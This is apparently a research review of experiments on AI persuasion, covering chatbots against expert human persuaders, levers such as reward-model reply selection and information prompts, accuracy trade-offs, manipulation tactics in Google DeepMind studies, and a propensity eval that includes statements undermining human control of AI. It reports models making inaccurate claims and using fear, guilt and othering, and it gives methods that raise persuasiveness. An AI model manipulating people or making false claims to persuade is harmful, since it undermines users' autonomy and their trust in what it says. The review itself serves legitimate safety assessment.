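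Salvi and colleagues measured agreement on a five-point scale and reported their results as odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In one condition, they gave GPT-4 the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. The odds of higher agreement with the opponent were 81.2% greater in this condition than against a human who didn't have that information, an odds ratio of 1.81. This doesn't mean that 81% more people changed their minds. For example, if 30% of those who debated a human ended up above some level of agreement, their odds would be 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.43. Multiplying by 1.81 gives odds of 0.78 for those who debated GPT-4, which is a probability of 44%, an increase of 14 percentage points. The confidence interval for the 81.2% runs from 26.0% to 160.7%, so the true advantage could be small or very large.

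Without the personal details, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% greater than a human's, with an interval from −16.2% to 77.3%. Only the version with personal details clearly outperformed humans, but showing that personalisation made the difference requires a direct comparison of the two versions. The original paper reported a significant difference between them (P = 0.04, where P is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were really none). In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) attributed that result to a calculation error. The corrected difference is 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6% and P = 0.07. The error went uncorrected for more than a year, even though the study had been preregistered and reviewed by a journal.

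### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to make the human side as strong as possible. Their laypeople were 132 Prolific workers. To find better persuaders, they held a four-round tournament with 1,154 workers and took 87 of the top performers into the main experiment. They also brought in 56 elite debaters. Four were world champions, and the rest had got to the semifinals or further in a major international competition. The debaters had three weeks' notice and about eight paid hours of research. A separate experiment used 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best persuaders among the tournament winners, debaters and canvassers won prizes of up to £1,000.

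The AI models were well-known commercial ones, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives effects in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Human persuaders | Their effect against a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
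| Elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The two figures in each row add up to AI's own effect, about 12.9 points. Among people who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans.

An average could hide a few exceptionally persuasive people, so the researchers also estimated an effect for each persuader in the first two experiments. The best human scored 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI average. The method pulls each person's score towards the group average to limit the effect of a few lucky conversations, but this may also underestimate people who really are exceptional. Without the adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were above AI's by a statistically significant margin, whereas chance alone would produce about 16 if humans and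 AI were equally persuasive.

The chat rules may have slowed the human persuaders, who could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. Both rules were there to keep them from using AI-written text, but a real canvasser who texts voters can have paragraphs ready to send. AI's lead over such a canvasser might be smaller.

### Coaching, speed and the number of claims

In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its prompt, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Their effect rose by 1.0 point to 9.7, but the increase was not significant (−0.5 to 2.5). AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. The starting figure is 6.0 instead of 4.6 because this analysis estimates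 AI's effect separately for each experiment, so the choice of statistical model changes the estimated lead by more than a point.

A different intervention removed the lead altogether. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore held some of the AI conversations to human length and speed. Delaying the replies was easy, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers set a new target each day:

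next target = (debaters' average − share of sample collected × AI's average so far) ÷ (1 − share of sample collected)

If the debaters average 51 words and the AI has averaged 60 at the halfway point, the next target is (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5 = 42 words. The AI finished with an average of 55 words.

Under these limits, the AI did as well as the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI did 4.2 points better than the restricted one (2.8 to 5.5). The researchers assigned people to these conditions at random, so the limits must have caused the drop. Conversations with the two versions had about the same number of turns, so the unrestricted AI's advantage did not come from longer conversations.

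However, the limits changed several things at once. They made messages shorter and slower, and they reduced claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. An automated system counted about 37 claims per conversation for the unrestricted AI and about 12 for the restricted one. Hackenburg and colleagues think the claims explain most of AI's lead. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, which suggests that false claims persuade too. Participants rarely noticed the false claims, and the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with the feeling that the partner had lied or made things up.

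An R² of 0.89 across 13 averages is weaker evidence than it sounds, because averaging removes most of the differences between individuals. Groups that make more claims may also differ in other ways. One comparison in the study also fits the explanation poorly. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to each of the debaters' conversations, an increase of 54%, so they still made fewer than five. The restricted AI made about 12 and did no better than the debaters. Either a debater's claim persuades more than an AI's, or the debaters had another strength that compensated for making fewer claims. The number of claims probably explains much of why the unrestricted AI did better than the restricted one, but less of how AI compares with people.

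### Donations and the follow-up

For the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues chose a task that suited the human persuaders. AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, supplied 18 canvassers. Each participant talked to a canvasser, talked to Claude Opus 4.6, or had a non-political chat with an AI as a control, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control chat, Claude increased the average donation by 21.3% of the bonus (about 21p) and the canvassers increased it by 6.6% (about 7p).

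The AI's effect was about 3.2 times the canvassers' (21.3p ÷ 6.6p). This ratio is much less certain than the difference of 14.7p, which has an interval from 11.3p to 18.1p, because the canvassers' own effect could lie anywhere between 1.5p and 11.6p. If the difference stays at 14.7p, the AI was about 11 times as effective at the lower end of that range and 2.3 times as effective at the upper end. The AI clearly raised more, but a headline that it is "three times as persuasive" as professionals relies on an imprecise estimate of the canvassers' effect. Also, £1 is a small sum, and the participants had only just received it.

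In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again. In the three experiments on attitudes, 2,782 people answered, about two thirds of the total, between 5 and 10 months after their conversations. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9). About 14% of AI's effect and 5% of the humans' remained, though the human figure is barely distinguishable from zero. AI's lead had fallen to 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4). The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, so these results deserve a little more caution than the main ones. They do weaken the suspicion that participants were only being polite, since few people would keep that up for so long.

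People from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave this time. A fading effect matters little to a fraudster, who already has the money, but an operation that wants to change votes would have to reach people shortly before the election or talk to them repeatedly. These experiments do not show whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

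### Why other experiments found no advantage

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and humans. It used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. The pooled value was 0.02, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If ratings on a 0–100 scale had a standard deviation of 30, that would be a difference of 0.6 points, with an interval from about −1.4 to 2.8. AI's 4.6-point lead over elite debaters is well above that range.

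The 12 estimates vary widely around their average. About 76% of that variation is beyond what chance would produce, so the studies do not seem to measure one common effect. The disputed studies differ in model, format and human comparison group.

| Study | Model | Format | Human side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hölbling and colleagues | GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Mostly single messages | Varied | g = 0.02, not significant |
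| Salvi and colleagues | GPT-4 without personal data | Timed debate, one or two sentences per stage | Other participants | Odds 22% greater for AI, not significant |
| Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Live chat during a quiz | Laypeople paid for success | AI ahead by 7.6 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Live chat, about 14 minutes | Laypeople to world champions, most with large prizes | AI ahead by 4.6 to 8.2 points |

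The meta-analysis covers older models. Its search ended in May 2025, and five of its 12 estimates came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. It has too few estimates to compare models reliably, so it cannot show how much their age matters. After adjusting for format and subject, the researchers found GPT-3 models more persuasive than GPT-4 models, which is hard to believe. They warn that this analysis may be overfitting, or treating chance patterns in the data as real effects.

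Format probably explains more. Seven of the 12 estimates came from single messages, many of them under 200 words. A person who writes one short message in advance has time to research and edit it, so a model's speed gives it no advantage, and the word limit keeps it from saying more. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to even shorter texts, and its human opponents wrote more than it did. The best evidence is the test that held AI to human length and speed, because it changed the format but kept the same models. The meta-analysis itself offers little support, because the difference between single messages and conversations was small and not significant when format was analyzed alone, and became large only in the analysis that may overfit.

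AI could also look more persuasive than it is if the human persuaders it is compared with are weak. Liu and colleagues raised this objection to earlier work, in which the human persuaders often had little reason to try. Weak competition cannot explain the result of the expert study, where the human persuaders were the strongest of all. An earlier version of Liu and colleagues' paper, with Philipp Schoenegger as first author, is among the seven studies in the meta-analysis.

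Researchers recruited 1,242 people through Prolific. Some took a quiz of 10 questions with two possible answers each, and were paid for correct answers. A human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards a randomly chosen answer, which was correct half the time, and the human persuaders earned a bonus for success. Someone who ignored the persuader would still pick the chosen answer about half the time. People picked it 59.9% of the time with a human persuader and 67.5% with Claude. Claude's lead was 10.3 percentage points when arguing for the wrong answer and 3.5 points when arguing for the right one, perhaps because people already knew many of the right answers and had less room to improve.

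The quiz also shows that writing more is not enough to outperform humans. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans 14. A second model, DeepSeek v3, wrote about 51 and misled people more often than the humans had, but its overall lead over them was not significant. That comparison is weaker because the humans came from the earlier experiment, and the researchers did not randomly assign participants between the two. Liu and colleagues traced part of Claude's success to words such as "absolutely" and "completely". In the expert study, AI used fewer such words than the humans and still outperformed them, so confident wording does not explain AI's advantage in general.

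Claude's lead also shrank during the session, starting at about 13 points and falling by about one point with each question, while the human persuaders' performance stayed level. Most of the decline came from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. People who remained at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it were less likely to follow Claude afterwards, but the same experience with a human persuader made no measurable difference. The participants in the expert study who failed to notice false claims were discussing policy, where they knew fewer facts against which to check a partner's claims.

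## Finding what makes a model persuasive

An experiment measures the effect of one model under one set of instructions. An operator who wants a larger effect can change the instructions, the model or its training, so an assessor has to know which of these changes matter. A test understates the risk if it leaves out the change that increases persuasion the most. Knowing the size of each effect also helps in choosing safeguards, because blocking a change that has little effect achieves little. For example, a rule that kept voter files away from chatbots might protect privacy, but it would hardly reduce persuasion if personal details make chatbots almost no more persuasive.

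*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest attempt to separate the possible causes. It reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, in which 19 models argued for 707 policy positions. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation's model, extra training, persuasion strategy and access to personal details, so that they could estimate the effect of each "lever". Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the control group had no persuasive conversation. The table shows the persuasive effect without each change and how many percentage points the change added.

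| Change | Gain | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 (GPT-4o), 3.6 (GPT-4.5) | 6.1, 6.9 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| The same, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Instruction to supply information | 2.3 | 8.3 |
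| Personal details about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The rows come from different sets of models, so small differences between them mean little. The first row matters for test design because an assessor who only had people read a model's text would have missed about a third of the model's persuasive effect in conversation.

### Size and ordinary post-training

The researchers measured a model's size by the number of arithmetic operations in its initial training. This is roughly six times the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) times the number of text fragments the model processes. Their smallest model had 0.5 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion fragments, which took about 7 × 10²¹ operations. The largest open model, Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters, took about 5,000 times as many.

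Large commercial models also differ from small ones in their post-training, so comparing them directly would mix the effects of size and post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave the same basic chat training to a set of open models, whose files anyone can download and modify. Among these, each tenfold increase in computation added 1.8 points (95% interval 1.4 to 2.3). Among models with their developers' own post-training, the gain was 0.3 points (interval −1.2 to 1.9). The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or xAI's Grok-3 (9.1), although by outside estimates those two were built with about five and twelve times as much computation.

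That version of GPT-4o also did 3.5 points better than the one from August 2024, slightly more than the 3.2 points the researchers would predict from a hundredfold increase in computation. They attribute the improvement to post-training, but they could not see what OpenAI had changed. OpenAI may not have been trying to make the model more persuasive. An assessor's result for one version may therefore not hold for the next, even if the model's name and size stay the same.

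### Training a model to persuade

The researchers also tried two ways of making models more persuasive. One was to train open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.3 points, which was not significant.

The other method used a reward model, a second model that scores replies. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations in which they knew how much each participant's view had changed, teaching it to predict that change from the conversation so far. In later chats, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn. The reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. The method requires no change to the persuading model.

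The method added 2.3 points for open models. Hackenburg and colleagues report that it raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Many models of this size run on a laptop. Commercial models gained less, perhaps because their drafts were so similar that the reward model had little to choose from. The researchers consider their results a lower bound, since all the drafts at a given turn followed the same persuasion strategy. A reward model that could also switch strategies would probably do better.

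A commercial developer's safeguards therefore can't prevent someone from building a model as persuasive as the developer's own from a few months earlier. That person may lack the training data, however, because few organisations have tens of thousands of conversations with a measured change of view at the end. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't allow Hackenburg and colleagues to share most transcripts from their study of expert persuaders, partly because transcripts annotated with persuasion outcomes could help train persuasive models. Campaign software that scores each voter's support, such as Convos, may already be collecting a rough substitute for this data.

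### Why information persuades

Each model in the levers study received one of eight prompts. The basic prompt only instructed the model to be as persuasive as it could. Six others each described a strategy: supplying facts and evidence, telling stories, using deep canvassing, appealing to what other people think, moral reframing (linking the position to the listener's own values), or arguing in the style of parliamentary debate. The last prompt let the model choose among all of these strategies.

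The information prompt worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points against 8.3 for the basic prompt. The next best added 1.4 points. Deep canvassing and moral reframing did worse than no strategy. This raises doubts about chatbots that imitate deep canvassing, such as those made by Vector, but the result applies to short chats about policy. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that such strategies may work less well when a machine uses them, for instance if people find its empathy less convincing, and may still work for human canvassers.

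Other levers seem to work partly by increasing the number of claims. The information prompt led the March 2025 GPT-4o to make more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. The reward model added about one claim per conversation in open models. In commercial models, it increased both claims and persuasion by less. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% among models with their developers' own post-training.

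These figures don't prove that adding a claim to a conversation adds 0.3 points. The researchers assigned prompts at random, but prompting a model for facts also changes the length, tone and structure of its replies. The average correlation between claims and persuasion across prompts was 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99, so it could be weak or nearly perfect. Hackenburg and colleagues found that claim density again correlated with persuasion in their later work on expert persuaders, and they list three possible explanations. Each claim may persuade a little. A long list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. Or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. As a safeguard, limiting the length of replies would help in all three cases, but teaching people to check claims would help less in the third, since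 they would be responding to the number of arguments.

Some evidence supports a rival explanation based on rapport. Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, had three older models reply to posts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Nearly all the replies expressed trust in the poster, often with the phrase in the title, whereas the human comments that had changed a poster's mind rarely did. In 83% of comparisons, paid raters thought the model's reply was more likely to change the poster's view. But the raters were guessing how the posters would react, and nobody asked the posters themselves. The expert study measured actual changes of view. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, values or listening than on facts, and they did no better in these than when they led with information.

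### Elections, with and without facts

People may be more attached to a candidate than to a view on a single policy. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,306 people before the 2024 US presidential election, 1,530 before the 2025 Canadian federal election and 2,118 before the 2025 Polish presidential election. Each participant talked to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Another experiment was about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics.

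The conversations changed candidate preferences in all three countries. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that in the US, a chat of about six minutes moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, and that some Trump supporters came to view Kamala Harris more favourably. About a third of the effect remained when Lin and colleagues contacted people again more than a month later. In the levers study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

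*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, says political advertising realistically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. The four-point effect isn't directly comparable because it measures a change in candidate ratings, and a Trump supporter who rates Harris 24 instead of 20 will still vote for Trump. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). That may have made them more guarded, though outside a study, people who distrust such a chatbot can close the window.

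The levers study tested what happens when a model uses more facts, and Lin and colleagues tested what happens when a model is told to use none. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on both papers, reports that the model became substantially less persuasive under that instruction. A model that can't mention facts probably also sounds evasive, so the loss of information may not explain the whole drop. Still, the results of the two tests are consistent, which makes it more likely that facts cause at least part of the effect.

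### Does it help to know the listener?

Concern about personalised persuasion dates from reports that the firm Cambridge Analytica targeted voters by psychological profile in 2016. Results differ on how much personalisation helps language models persuade. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz and colleagues, 2024), messages that ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological traits were significantly more persuasive than messages without personalisation, according to Dönmez and Falenska's summary. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4's apparent gain from personal details is no longer significant after the correction.

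Hackenburg and colleagues tested three methods of personalization. The simplest included the participant's initial rating and written explanation of it in the prompt. The other two used this information and nine further details, such as age, party and trust in AI, to train either the persuading model or the reward model. The average gain was 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point.

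| Study | What the model knew | Format | Personalised version compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | Psychological traits | Written message | A message without personalisation |
| Salvi and colleagues | Age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics | Timed debate, one or two sentences per stage | A human, or GPT-4 without the details |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Initial view and reasons, sometimes with nine more details | Open chat | A model without the details |

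The three studies use the same word for different things. The writer of a single message knows only what the file says about the reader. In an open chat, people say what they think and what worries them, and even a model without a file can respond to that. The levers study therefore measures only what a file adds to an ordinary conversation, and its small effect is compatible with a larger one for single messages. It is also compatible with the debate results, because their corrected interval includes both no benefit and a very large one.

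The benefit of personalisation also depends on how much people differ in what persuades them. If the same argument works best on nearly everyone, tailoring it to each person adds little. The levers study suggests that people differ only modestly, at least on UK policy issues. It is by far the largest of the three studies, so an assessor should probably expect personal details to add little to a short political chat. But the study did not test whether an operator could use personal data to find the most vulnerable people, or whether an assistant becomes more persuasive after months of gathering information about someone. Those uses matter more for fraud and dependence than for policy debates.

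### More persuasive, less accurate

The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. They counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate, and 81% met that threshold. To check the ratings, two professional fact-checkers scored 198 messages, and their scores correlated at 0.84 with the automated ones. All 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so the check is weaker for the other models.

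Several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. With the information prompt, 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. GPT-4.5 was also less accurate with the information prompt, at 56% compared with 70% in one experiment and 72% compared with 82% in another. The reward model lowered accuracy in open models by 2.2 percentage points, and the newer GPT-4o was 12.5 points less accurate than the older one. A model that is repeatedly asked for more evidence may run out of solid facts and use doubtful ones.

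Persuasiveness and accuracy do not always trade off, however. Among the open models with identical chat training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training on persuasive conversations improved accuracy by 4.9 points and had no significant effect on persuasion. An operator may therefore be able to get a model that is both persuasive and accurate, but has no reason to expect that optimising for persuasion will make it accurate.

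The findings also do not show that models persuade people by deceiving them, because deception is deliberate and an inaccurate claim may be an ordinary mistake. Falsehood did not seem to add persuasive power either. When the researchers told a large Llama model to fabricate information, its persuasive effect fell by 0.7 points, which was not significant. Across conditions, more inaccurate claims did not go with more persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. David Rand, an author of both the *Science* and the *Nature* paper, told Science News that lies are not more compelling than truth (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

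The fabrication test was weak, though, because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A larger increase might have made the model more persuasive or less. The expert study provides better evidence that false claims work about as well as true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and with people's sense that they had learned a lot. If listeners don't penalise errors, a lie is no more persuasive than a true claim, but a persuader who is willing to lie always has more claims to make.

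Accuracy can also depend on which side a model argues for. In all three countries studied by Lin and colleagues, models made more inaccurate claims when they supported the right-leaning candidate, even when instructed to be truthful. The study does not establish why, though the training text may contain better evidence for some claims than for others. An assessor who tests a campaign chatbot only when it argues for one candidate could misjudge its accuracy when it argues for the other.

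### Combining the levers

A determined operator would combine several ways of making a model more persuasive. To estimate the combined effect, Hackenburg and colleagues used machine learning to predict the effect of every combination of model, prompt, personalisation and post-training they had tried. They then measured the actual effect in the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. They predicted each conversation's effect from other parts of the data, so they could not select a conversation because of its own lucky result.

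The effect in these conversations was 15.9 points overall and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed, compared with 9.4 points overall in the average condition. The models made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. They therefore made nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

Testing the settings one at a time would have missed some of this, because some of them reinforce each other. For example, the information prompt increased the persuasiveness of GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o more than that of the older GPT-4o. An assessor who can afford only one test should therefore combine the strongest known settings, then remove them one by one if the budget allows.

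The models in the levers study are now well out of date. Hackenburg and colleagues used newer models in the expert study and found that accuracy still varied widely. On average, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate. The researchers call Claude Opus 4.6 the most consistently persuasive model in their experiments on attitudes, but it differs from its rivals in too many ways to identify the cause. Many newer models also reason step by step before they reply, but the available experiments don't compare the same model with and without this reasoning, so its effect on persuasion is still unknown.

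### Changing minds and getting people to act

The factors discussed so far all concern attitudes. In the petition experiments described earlier, the chatbot versions that most improved opinions were not the ones that gained the most signatures, and Hackenburg and colleagues looked for the reason. In the first experiment, the information prompt increased support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but it raised signing by 12 percentage points, compared with 13 for the others. Conditions in which people said they had learned more also changed attitudes more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments, but the correlations with signing were −0.15 and −0.16, and neither was significant.

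The second experiment, in March 2026, compared eight strategies for getting people to act. Giving people information about the issue was the weakest, though it still increased signing by 16.2 percentage points. Commitment escalation, in which the model leads someone from shared values to an explicit promise, added 20.6 points. Helping people plan when, where and how they would sign added 21.2, and a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies added 23.7. Each strategy had only about 1,000 participants, so a gap of two or three points between adjacent strategies could easily be due to chance, but the gap between the top and bottom is less likely to be.

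A likely explanation is that people need reasons to adopt a view, but prompting to act on one they already hold. Campaigns have long distinguished persuading opponents from mobilising supporters. Existing supporters supplied most of the extra signatures, and more facts about the cause would have made little difference to them.

Information can still be useful if it concerns the action itself. In the donation experiment with professional canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues told Claude to explain what a donation to Save the Children would achieve, and it raised far more than the canvassers did. Participants also rated Claude higher on all seven techniques the researchers asked about, and the difference was largest for helping them plan how to act. But people may rate everything about a conversation more highly if it convinced them, so these ratings are weak evidence of what caused the donations.

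An assessor should therefore choose which persuasion methods to test according to the harm. The information prompt suits an estimate of how far a chatbot could shift opinion on a policy. For a scam, or a campaign to get sympathisers to protest in the streets, testing that prompt alone could understate the effect by about a third, if the petition results apply to those cases. That is a large assumption, since signing a petition takes a minute and costs nothing. Neither the petition results nor the £1 donation results show which strategies would persuade someone to hand over their savings or break the law.

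## Testing for manipulation, willingness to argue for harm, and unrequested influence

The experiments described so far measure efficacy. They do not show whether a model changed minds by fair means, or whether it tried manipulative tactics that failed. They also usually tell the model to persuade, so they cannot detect a writing assistant that shifts its users' opinions without being told to. And no ethics board would let researchers try to talk real people into terrorism, so for the most dangerous positions, assessors can only test whether the model is willing to argue for them.

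Researchers use "propensity" both for how often a model uses manipulative tactics and for how often it agrees to argue for a harmful position. These need separate tests because a model could refuse every extremist request and still make people feel guilty about their diet, or it could argue for a conspiracy theory in a calm, reasonable tone.

### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people: 3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. They ran studies on public policy, finance and health in each country. In the policy studies, participants considered a proposal such as a national minimum wage for India. In the finance studies, they divided a hypothetical sum between a stable fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two supplements, one more effective and the other with fewer side effects.

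Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the subject. About a third of them read the static cards, and the others chatted with the model for at least five exchanges. About half of the chats used the prompt that gave the model only a covert goal, and the rest used the one that also named manipulative tactics.

The researchers looked for eight tactics: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, "othering and maligning" (blaming or denigrating an out-group), sowing doubt about the people and institutions around the user, and sowing doubt about the user's judgement or memory. They worked with outside experts to choose these from the longer list by El-Sayed and colleagues.

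They measured changes of belief in two ways. A belief "flipped" if someone who began on the opposite side crossed the midpoint of the scale. It "strengthened" if someone who began neutral or in agreement moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. Participants could then act on their views. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and give part of a bonus to a civic group. In the finance studies, they could ask to see an adviser and stake a bonus on their chosen investments. In the health studies, they could ask for advice and give up a bonus for a trial of the supplement. Participants learned afterwards that the civic groups, funds and supplements did not exist.

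The table shows the percentage of participants with each outcome, calculated from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published.

| Outcome | Subject | Cards | Model with goal only | Model with goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped belief | Policy | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| | Finance | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| | Health | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| Strengthened belief | Policy | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| | Finance | 17 | 42 | 49 |
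| | Health | 58 | 50 | 59 |
| Committed money | Policy | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| | Finance | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| | Health | 10 | 10 | 11 |

Compared with the cards, the model did best in finance and worst in health. With the tactics prompt, the odds of a flipped belief were 3.4 times those with the cards in finance, 2.1 times in policy and 1.4 times in health. In health, the model given only a goal strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did.

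The cards account for part of this pattern. The finance cards strengthened only 17% of beliefs and the health cards 58%, perhaps because the health cards were presented as reviews by people who had tried the supplements. With the tactics prompt, the model strengthened beliefs more often in health than in finance. It flipped more beliefs in finance, but about half of its extra advantage over the cards there arose because the finance cards were weak. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the cards may have affected the results. They also suggest that the model's health safeguards made it follow its instructions rigidly, since participants found it more repetitive and less helpful on health. These results therefore don't show that people are hard to manipulate about their health.

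Results in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, participants there were more willing to commit to an action, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. A developer that tests only on British and American participants could therefore misjudge the effect in India, and if it measured only beliefs, it could be wrong about whether it had overestimated or underestimated that effect.

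### Did the tactics make a difference?

A second language model checked the policy conversations for the tactics. It flagged at least one in 30.3% of replies when the prompt included instructions to use them and in 8.8% when the prompt gave only a goal. Fear, othering and guilt were the most common. Despite the gap in frequency, the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes.

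This result is easy to overstate. The policy versions flipped 49% and 46% of opposing beliefs, and a rough calculation from the counts puts the true difference between a loss of 3 points and a gain of 10. Across all three subjects, the tactics prompt did significantly better in three of 12 comparisons, two of them in health. But Akbulut and colleagues counted tactics only in policy conversations, because they had checked the judge only on that subject. The number of tactics the model used in the health conversations is therefore unknown, though the instruction to use them seems to have helped most there.

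The judge's figures are also uncertain. Its ratings matched those of experts on 94.8% of clear examples. On a harder set of replies that an earlier judge had flagged, they matched those of human raters only 57.3% of the time, and about three in ten of its flags were wrong by the raters' standard. In a small sample, agreement between experts and the judge was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Between experts and laypeople it was −0.046, no better than chance. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge has learned a more stable standard than laypeople use. An agreement of 0.15 is weak support for that, though the judge can still detect differences as large as 8.8% versus 30.3%.

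The researchers then looked at whether conversations with a given tactic were more likely to end in a change of belief or an action. In the corrected version of the paper, which fixes an error in how the team filtered the data, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. Othering and casting doubt on the user's surroundings were associated with more change of belief.

These correlations do not show that fear backfires or that othering works, because the researchers did not assign tactics at random. The model used different tactics as the conversation developed, and it may have used fear when someone was already resisting, so fear would appear in failed conversations without having caused the failures. Othering may be correlated with success because some proposals both invite it and are easier to argue for. The researchers also tested many pairs of tactics and outcomes without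 correcting for the number of tests, so some of the correlations may be due to chance.

The correlations do give a reason not to rely on a single count of tactics, because the count could stay the same while a model switched from a tactic that fails to one that succeeds. To find out what each tactic does, researchers could randomly assign people to versions of a model that are each told to use a different tactic. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King's 2026 summary for Google DeepMind, also calls for more research on how the tactics work and warns that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The summary adds that the study did not test safeguards on subjects such as terrorism and child safety, which the company examines separately.

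### Willingness to argue for harm

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test for such subjects, the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE). Most of the lead researchers work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. The test uses three models. The first is the model being tested, which is prompted to persuade a user of a statement. The second plays the user, whose initial belief in the statement is between 0 and 20 on a 100-point scale. The third judges whether each of the first model's messages attempts to persuade, regardless of its effect.

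The 600 statements fall into six categories of 100 each: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial claims, conspiracy theories, statements that would undermine human control of AI, and plainly harmful acts such as abducting people for ransom. The score depends on the tested model's messages, not on any change in the simulated user's beliefs, so it matters less that the simulated user is unrealistic.

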